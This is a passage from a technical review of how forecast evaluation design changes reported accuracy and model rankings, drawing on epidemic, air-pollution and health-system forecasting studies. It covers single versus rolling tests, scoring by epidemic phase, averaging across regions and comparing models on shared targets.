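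Their theory requires a training window with a fixed maximum length, so that old data drop out and estimation error never vanishes. This condition allows a sliding window but rules out an expanding one. SpatialEpiBench's parameters meet it, though its hyperparameters always depend on the first window. For a frozen model, West and McCracken showed that averaging over more origins does not remove the error from its single fit.

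Giacomini and White also ask whether information available at the origin predicts which method will do better. Their null hypothesis is

$$E\left[L_{1,t+h}-L_{2,t+h}\mid \mathcal F_t\right]=0,$$

where $\mathcal F_t$ is everything known at origin $t$. In an epidemic, a researcher could regress the loss differences on the latest growth rate. If one model does better when admissions are rising and the other when they are falling, the average difference may be zero even though an agency could gain by switching between them. McCracken (2020), in a paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, emphasises how unlikely this null hypothesis is to hold. Rejecting it is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the size of the predicted gain matters more.

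### The score depends on which phases the test includes

Lopez and colleagues classified each state's weeks by the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A week counted as increasing if this number was above 1 with 90% probability, and as decreasing if it was below 1 with the same probability. Peaks and low points (nadirs) lay between these phases.

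Measured against the baseline's average over all phases, most models did better at peaks and nadirs than while cases were rising or falling. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%. Forecasts that clearly predicted a rise were most common for weeks at the peak, when the rise was ending. CDC published its last case forecasts in December 2021, and cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

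Over the whole period, 7 of 22 teams beat the persistence baseline for states and territories, and 11 of 22 beat it nationally. Those counts depend on how many weeks fell in each epidemic phase as well as on the models. Suppose a model has a mean WIS of 8 against the baseline's 10 in quiet weeks, and 60 against the baseline's 50 in growth weeks. Its relative WIS is 0.94 if 10% of the test weeks are growth weeks and the rest are quiet, but 1.13 if half are growth weeks. A single split that ends in a quiet summer could therefore make this model look useful, while one that ends during a new wave could make it look worse than persistence.

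Lopez and colleagues estimated the phase results with a regression that does not account for correlation over time within a state or for waves shared between states, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their main findings held up when they left out weeks with revised data or unusual counts.

### How to average over places and phases

Large places and peaks can dominate a mean of raw WIS, just as they can dominate an RMSE. Suppose a model has a mean WIS of 900 in a large state and 15 in a small one, while the baseline has 1,000 and 10. The ratio of the two overall means is 0.91, so the model seems to be 9% better, although it is 50% worse in the small state. The geometric mean of the two states' ratios, 0.9 and 1.5, is 1.16.

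Both averages are valid. A national agency distributing a fixed stock of antiviral drugs may care most about the total error, while a small state's health department needs to know how well the model performs in that state. Relative scores are more useful for the health department, but they are unstable when the baseline's error is close to zero, as it often is in small counties with few cases.

Another option is to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, after adding 1 to avoid the logarithm of zero. Forecasting 100 cases when 200 occur then gives almost the same error as forecasting 1,000 when 2,000 occur. Forecasts of half and double the outcome also have nearly equal errors on the log scale, whereas on the original scale, forecasts of 50 and 200 for an outcome of 100 have absolute errors of 50 and 100. Log scores suit a test of how well models predict growth rates,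 but they suit hospital planning less well because a shortage of 1,000 beds matters more than a shortage of 100.

Taking logarithms of the scores themselves is a different step, which reduces the influence of a few very bad forecasts. McDonald and colleagues found that CHNG-CLI, a heavily revised insurance series, looked better under a geometric mean of WIS than under an ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is still the right choice if an agency mainly wants to avoid very bad forecasts.

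Scoring each epidemic phase separately shows differences that an overall average hides, and both McDonald and colleagues and SpatialEpiBench report some scores by phase. But each phase provides fewer independent examples than the full test. A record with three waves has only three growth phases, however many weeks and states they cover.

### Comparing models on the same targets

When models skip different weeks, their average scores cover different parts of the epidemic. LNQ-ens1, an ensemble of three machine-learning models, beat every other entry on most of the measures Lopez and colleagues used. But it submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, so its scores exclude the Delta and Omicron waves, when many of the other models did badly.

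The pairwise relative WIS that hubs use corrects for some of this, but it can't measure how a model would have done in weeks it missed, and those weeks can still affect the ranking. Suppose models A and B score the same until June, both with a WIS 0.7 times the baseline's. A then stops forecasting, while B continues through a difficult wave and finishes with a WIS 0.85 times the baseline's over the full period. With only these two models and the baseline in the comparison, A's pairwise relative WIS is 0.75 and B's is 0.80, so A ranks higher even though the two tied on every target they both forecast.

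Scoring models only on the targets that all of them forecast removes this advantage. Using shared targets also matters in tests of evaluation methods. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) found in air-pollution data that changing the scored targets could reverse their result. However, using only shared targets makes the comparison smaller. Coroneo and colleagues included only teams that had submitted every week, which left eight, and LNQ-ens1 could be compared with its rivals only up to June 2021. A hub can publish the shared-target comparison beside the full ranking and list the waves that each model missed.

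## How far does the choice of test change reported accuracy and rankings?

A switch from a single split to a rolling test with retraining can raise or lower a model's reported error. A frozen model may look worse than a refitted one because its parameters are out of date, or better because its test period was easy. Let $F(A)$ be the frozen model's average error over the single split's test weeks $A$, and let $R(B)$ be the refitted model's average error over the rolling test's weeks $B$. Then

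$$F(A)-R(B)=\big[F(A)-R(A)\big]+\big[R(A)-R(B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of refitting, measured on the same weeks, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of weeks. Suppose the frozen model misses by 100 admissions on average, and refitting would reduce this to 90 in the same weeks. Over the whole rolling test, which includes a severe early season, the refitted model misses by 120. The published errors are then 100 and 120, so refitting seems to have increased the error, although it reduced it by 10% on the same weeks. Researchers can detect this only if they also calculate $R(A)$, which is 90 here.

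Changing the test design changes the ranking only if it affects some models more than others. A single split can leave a long gap between training and testing, which hurts fitted models but not persistence (repeating the last observed value). Rolling-origin retraining on a short sliding window particularly disadvantages neural networks. Either design can therefore make a neural network rank below persistence.

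The choice of test weeks can also change the rankings if one model forecasts rises better and another forecasts declines better. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) fixed the dates of each wave before comparing any methods, so the weeks could not be chosen to favor one method.

### Most models lose to persistence in SpatialEpiBench

Lyu and colleagues used their rolling protocol to test 11 spatial methods, which draw on data from neighbouring regions, and three baselines that do not: persistence, ARIMA and the linear model DLinear. Across 11 datasets, every method beat persistence on fewer than half of its predictions, and almost all had a higher RMSE. Even during outbreaks, when persistence should be easy to beat, all but two methods did significantly worse than it, with up to 12% higher error. The 12% may instead compare error in outbreaks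 with error over all periods, because the spatial methods' error was 1.82 times that of persistence in a supplementary average over twelve COVID-era datasets. All the methods strongly underpredicted outbreaks and slightly overpredicted the rest of the time.

In some datasets, the win rates make the methods look worse than they are. If a region reports no cases today and none on the target date, persistence is exactly right and no other method can beat it. Zeros make up 52% of the Australian case data and 38% of the Canadian, so win rates below one half are almost inevitable in those two datasets. In most of the others, zeros are too rare to explain the low win rates. When Lyu and colleagues left out zeros and outliers, many methods' errors fell by 10 to 25%.

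They also tried adding epidemic knowledge to the networks, such as calendar information or the equations of a standard epidemic model. Choosing the best combination for each method and dataset reduced RMSE by 9% on average, and some methods then beat persistence. This gain is an optimistic estimate because it depends on knowing in advance which combination to use.

There were some exceptions at longer horizons on weekly data. For influenza-like illness, every method was less accurate than persistence one week ahead, but some were slightly more accurate four weeks ahead. For RSV admissions, the graph network STGCN had an RMSE of 0.753, compared with 0.988 for persistence, and a model without spatial information had 0.687. Persistence is a weaker baseline in both cases because the incidence of a strongly seasonal disease can change a lot in four weeks.

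The influenza exception is less impressive when compared with a seasonal baseline that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier. This baseline had an RMSE of 0.82, against 1.08 for persistence and 0.824 for STGCN, the best of the other methods on this dataset. The networks received only the latest 12 weeks as input, so they could not use last year's value as this baseline does. For weekly deaths from pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19, the seasonal baseline was much worse than persistence, with an RMSE of 1.09 against 0.58.

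Lyu and colleagues didn't run a single-split version of their benchmark, so their results can't show that earlier papers reported better accuracy because they used a single split. Cola-GNN and EpiGNN beat their competitors in their own papers but did poorly in this benchmark. The tests differed in much more than the refitting schedule. The earlier ones used longer training periods, 20 input observations instead of 12, and mostly longer forecast horizons. They also left out persistence, so both networks might have lost to it under the original split as well. A proper control would score frozen and refitted versions of each network on the same forecast origins.

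### Air pollution provides a closer comparison

The closest thing to such a control comes from forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. It began with a result from one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) measured skill as 1 minus a model's error divided by that of persistence, so a positive value means the model did better than persistence. With a single split, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a skill of 0.23 to 0.30 at horizons of one to seven days. In a rolling test with monthly refits, its one-day skill fell to −0.19, while SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, had positive skill and beat XGBoost at every horizon.

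"Reversal" overstates this result. The single split tested only 2023, while the rolling test covered 2020 to 2023, so the two skill scores are calculated over different sets of days. SARIMA has no score under the single split, so there was no earlier ranking of SARIMA and XGBoost to reverse.

Monahan and da Silva reran the Elche test on a more complete version of the data and found a one-day skill of +0.13 for XGBoost under rolling evaluation. The skill was negative again (−0.15) when they applied a strict quality filter that removed more days. Missing data may therefore have contributed as much to the original result as the choice of test.

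The main study used daily data from 2015 to 2023 from 425 background stations in Europe and 365 monitors in the United States. It compared persistence, SARIMA and XGBoost at each station, at horizons of one to seven days. Both protocols scored forecasts from the start of each month over the last two years of the series (about 24 origins), so the targets were identical. The single split trained the models on the first 75% of the data before those two years, while the rolling test refitted them every month.

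They measured how far the ranking moved with a score based on Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings. At horizon $h$, let $C_h$ be the number of pairs of models that both protocols put in the same order, and $D_h$ the number that they put in opposite orders. The displacement score for a station is

$$\mathrm{PSS}=\frac17\sum_{h=1}^{7}(1-\tau_h),\qquad \tau_h=\frac{C_h-D_h}{C_h+D_h}.$$

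The displacement is 0 if the rankings are identical at every horizon and 2 if they are completely reversed. Unrelated rankings would give an average of 1. Three models form three pairs, and each pair that changes order at a given horizon adds 2/3 to the displacement at that horizon. If the single split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third at horizon $h$, and the rolling test swaps the first two, then $\tau_h=1/3$ and the displacement at that horizon is 0.67.

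Monahan and da Silva also recorded a change of winner if the best model differed at four or more of the seven horizons. To judge whether these changes were large, they measured how much the results varied when they kept the same protocol and altered only a minor setting.

| Comparison on identical targets | Displacement, Europe | Winner changed, Europe | Displacement, US | Winner changed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
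| Single split against rolling test | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| Rolling test with refits moved by 15 days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
| Single split with the end of training moved by 1 or 3 months | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |

A score of 0.801 means that on average 1.2 of the three pairs changed order, compared with 1.5 for unrelated rankings, so the ranking from one protocol poorly predicted the ranking from the other. Neighbouring stations share weather and pollution, which makes the European estimate less precise than one from 425 independent stations. The 95% interval for the share of stations where the winner changed is 22% to 48%. In a second round, on 791 set-aside European stations, the winner changed at 20% of background stations and 23% of traffic and industrial ones.

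Adding six models, for a total of nine, raised the share of stations where the choice of test changed the winner to 60.2% in Europe and 67.4% in the United States, because more models were nearly tied for first place. The displacement score fell to 0.540 in Europe because many pairs further apart in the ranking kept their order. Minor settings also mattered more with nine models. Moving the refits by 15 days changed the winner at 22.8% of European stations, so part of the 60.2% reflects how easily the winner could change under any protocol.

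The single split also left a long gap between training and testing, with a median of 637 days in Europe. To test whether old training data explained the result, Monahan and da Silva repeated the European comparison with training data that ran up to the test period. Displacement fell only from 0.801 to 0.773.

### Changing the scored dates can look like changing the method

Monahan and da Silva found that moving the rolling calendar by 15 days produced a ranking displacement of 0.230 when every target stayed the same, compared with 0.801 for switching protocols. In an early version of the check, the scored dates changed along with the calendar, and the displacement was 0.721. That result nearly led them to conclude that switching protocols mattered little more than moving the calendar.

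With about 24 forecasts at each horizon, a few unusual days can decide which model ranks first. The early check compared rankings from different sets of days, so it counted changes caused by unusual days as an effect of the refit date. The problem was even worse with nine models. The top model changed at 85.9% of stations when only 0.5% of the targets matched, compared with 22.8% when all of them matched.

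### Did the frozen models receive new observations?

Monahan and da Silva do not say whether their single-split models received the latest observations at each origin. If the models did not, the 35.3% combines the effect of refitting with the effect of fresh input, and the effect of fresh input could be much larger.

Some of the results suggest that displacement came from a lack of recent observations rather than from outdated parameters. Displacement was greatest one day ahead, at 0.910, and fell to about 0.591 at the longest horizon. Recent observations also help most at short horizons. Suppose each day's departure from the average pollution level is 0.6 times the previous day's departure plus random noise. The best possible forecast without recent observations then has a 56% higher expected squared error than the best forecast with them one day ahead, but less than 0.1% higher seven days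 ahead. Outdated parameters would not obviously produce this pattern, and in influenza data the effect of refitting grows with the horizon.

The result of the test with no training gap is also hard to explain by refitting alone. At the first origin, the frozen and refitted models would have had almost the same training data, and they would have diverged only over the next two years. It would be surprising if this divergence changed the rankings nearly as much as random shuffling would.

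Outdated inputs could also explain why the single split separated the models more clearly than the rolling test did. Monahan and da Silva calculated which models the data could not rule out as the best. Under the rolling test, the data could not rule out any of the three in 65.3% of station and horizon combinations, compared with only 9.1% under the single split. In the example above, persistence with a fresh value has a squared error 25% higher than that of the best one-day forecast. With a value from long ago, its squared error is 100% higher than that of the best forecast available without fresh input.

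These clues are circumstantial, and checking the published code should settle the question. Until then, it is safest to treat the 35.3% as the effect of replacing one whole protocol with another.

### A new winner may be barely better

The air-pollution study measured changes in rank and did not report how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by choosing the wrong model. The loss may often be small. Monahan and da Silva found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between models at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Average displacement was 0.624 at those stations and 0.844 at the others, so rankings changed more where the models were harder to tell apart. If two models have RMSEs of 10.0 and 10.1, ranking the wrong one first would raise a forecaster's RMSE by only 1%.

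Averaging the rankings from up to 15 runs of one protocol still left the two protocols with different winners at 33 to 37% of European stations. Features of the series such as volatility explained only about a tenth of the variation, so the researchers could not predict which stations would be sensitive to the choice of protocol.

The effect could also be larger or smaller for epidemics than for daily pollution. Weather can change PM10 within a day, while epidemic waves last weeks or months, and a new variant can make a model that isn't retrained outdated everywhere at once.

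### Refitting alone has a small effect on influenza forecasts

The PatchTST experiment by Jafari and colleagues provides the clearest epidemic evidence because they varied only the refitting interval. The gain was small on average but differed by horizon, as the mean squared errors in the table show.

| Weeks between refits | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 |
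| 100 | 0.131 | 0.345 | 0.534 | 0.698 |
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.343 | 0.529 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.346 | 0.526 | 0.684 |

Refitting made no difference to accuracy one week ahead. Four weeks ahead, the most frequent schedule reduced squared error by 5%, or just under 3% in RMSE. This is probably because a forecast for next week depends mostly on the latest observations, while a forecast for next month depends more on what the model has learned about how seasons develop. The first increase in refitting frequency, from every 200 weeks to every 100, produced about 70% of the average gain.

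Such gains would hardly have changed the ranking. Refitting PatchTST on the most frequent schedule would have moved it from seventh place to a tie for fifth if its competitors had not been refitted. Average errors in the full comparison ranged from 0.382 to 0.962, so the choice of model mattered far more than the refitting schedule. Pretraining PatchTST on influenza admissions and fitting it once reduced its average error by 6%, more than any refitting schedule did.

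The experiment covers only one network and one disease. It also can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, since every refit used a longer history.

Two COVID-19 studies also compared different tests, but neither isolates the effect of refitting. *Bridging the Clinical Expertise Gap* (2025) presents a forecasting website and tests it on four datasets, one of them daily COVID-19 data. Results were typically better with an expanding window than with a single split. However, an expanding window can also shorten the time between the latest data and the forecast date, which would improve the scores even if refitting did not help.

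*A Novel Framework for Modeling Quarantinable Disease Transmission* (2025) forecasts the next day's counts from a 30-day window that moves forward one day at a time. ARIMA and exponential smoothing predicted confirmed cases better in this test than in the paper's "progressive" test. A standard epidemic model, the weakest method, did poorly in both.

### Health-system forecasts under two tests

In *Assessing the informative value of macroeconomic indicators for public health forecasting*, Chakraborty, Khan and Ghosal (2026) used both designs on a different kind of health data. They predicted monthly US employment in health care and social assistance, applications to start businesses in that sector, and spending on health-care construction. The inputs were the previous month's values of six economic indicators, such as retail sales and the trade balance.

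For the single split, they trained six models on data from February 2005 to January 2021 and tested them on the following four years. For the rolling test, they trained each model on 12 months of data, tested it on the next four months, and then moved the window forward. The table compares the results by RMSE. Its last column gives the displacement in the six models' rankings, calculated with the formula from the air-pollution study.

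| Target | Best model, single split | Best model, rolling test | Random forest's RMSE, single split | Random forest's RMSE, rolling test | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Random forest | Random forest | 809 | 285 | 0.27 |
| Business applications | Random forest | Random forest | 1,737 | 1,686 | 0.27 |
| Construction spending | Neural network (L-BFGS) | Random forest | 9,448 | 1,814 | 0.40 |

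A model that isn't retrained can forecast badly when a series moves outside its past range, as the construction spending results show. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a value higher than any it was trained on. Construction spending accelerated late in the pandemic, after the single split's training period had ended. In that test, the neural network, which could extrapolate, ranked first. In the rolling test, the forest's training data were never more than 16 months old, and it ranked first. An influenza model trained only on mild seasons could fail in the same way in a severe one.

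The lower rolling errors don't isolate the benefit of refitting, because each rolling fit also used 12 months of data instead of 192, and the rolling test covered calmer years before 2021. ARIMA failed to produce forecasts for some early windows, so its rolling score covers fewer months than the other models' scores. Chakraborty and colleagues included no persistence baseline, which would have been hard to beat on employment because employment usually changes little from month to month.

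Switching to a rolling test can lower one measure of error while raising another. For business applications, the random forest's RMSE fell by 3% in the rolling test, but its RMSE divided by the average observed value rose from 0.067 to 0.093. This ratio rose because the rolling test included earlier years with fewer applications, which lowered the average.

### Effect sizes by cause

The table lists the measured effects, including those of finalised data and window length. The effects are measured differently, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. None of the epidemic studies compares a full ranking of models under a single split with one under a rolling test on the same targets.

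| What changed | Measured effect | Study | Epidemic data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalised data instead of vintages, for all models | Results up to 10% better, with a change in the order of models | McDonald and colleagues | Yes |
| Finalised data for the new model only | Much, perhaps all, of an 11% lead over a hub's ensemble | Bracher and Funk | Yes |
| Refits every 10 weeks instead of every 200 | Mean squared error 4% lower on average, with no gain at 1 week and 5% at 4 weeks | Jafari and colleagues | Yes |
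| One refit of Google Flu Trends after its large failure | Mean absolute error down from 4.6 to 2.4 percentage points over five weeks | Copeland and colleagues | Yes |
| Training window of 200 observations instead of 100 | Best method's RMSE between 10% lower and 3.5% higher | Lyu and colleagues | Yes |
| Seasonal baseline instead of persistence | Baseline's RMSE 24% lower for influenza-like illness and 88% higher for respiratory deaths | Lyu and colleagues | Yes |
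| No retraining for a year | Point forecast error less than 5% higher for most models | Zanotti | No, retail |
| Rolling test instead of a single split, on the same targets | Different winner at 35.3% of European and 31.5% of US stations | Monahan and da Silva | No, air pollution |
| Refit dates moved by 15 days, on the same targets | Different winner at 4.9% of European and 6.3% of US stations | Monahan and da Silva | No, air pollution |
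| Refitting, window length and test period together | Random forest's RMSE 3% to 81% lower | Chakraborty and colleagues | No, health-system capacity |
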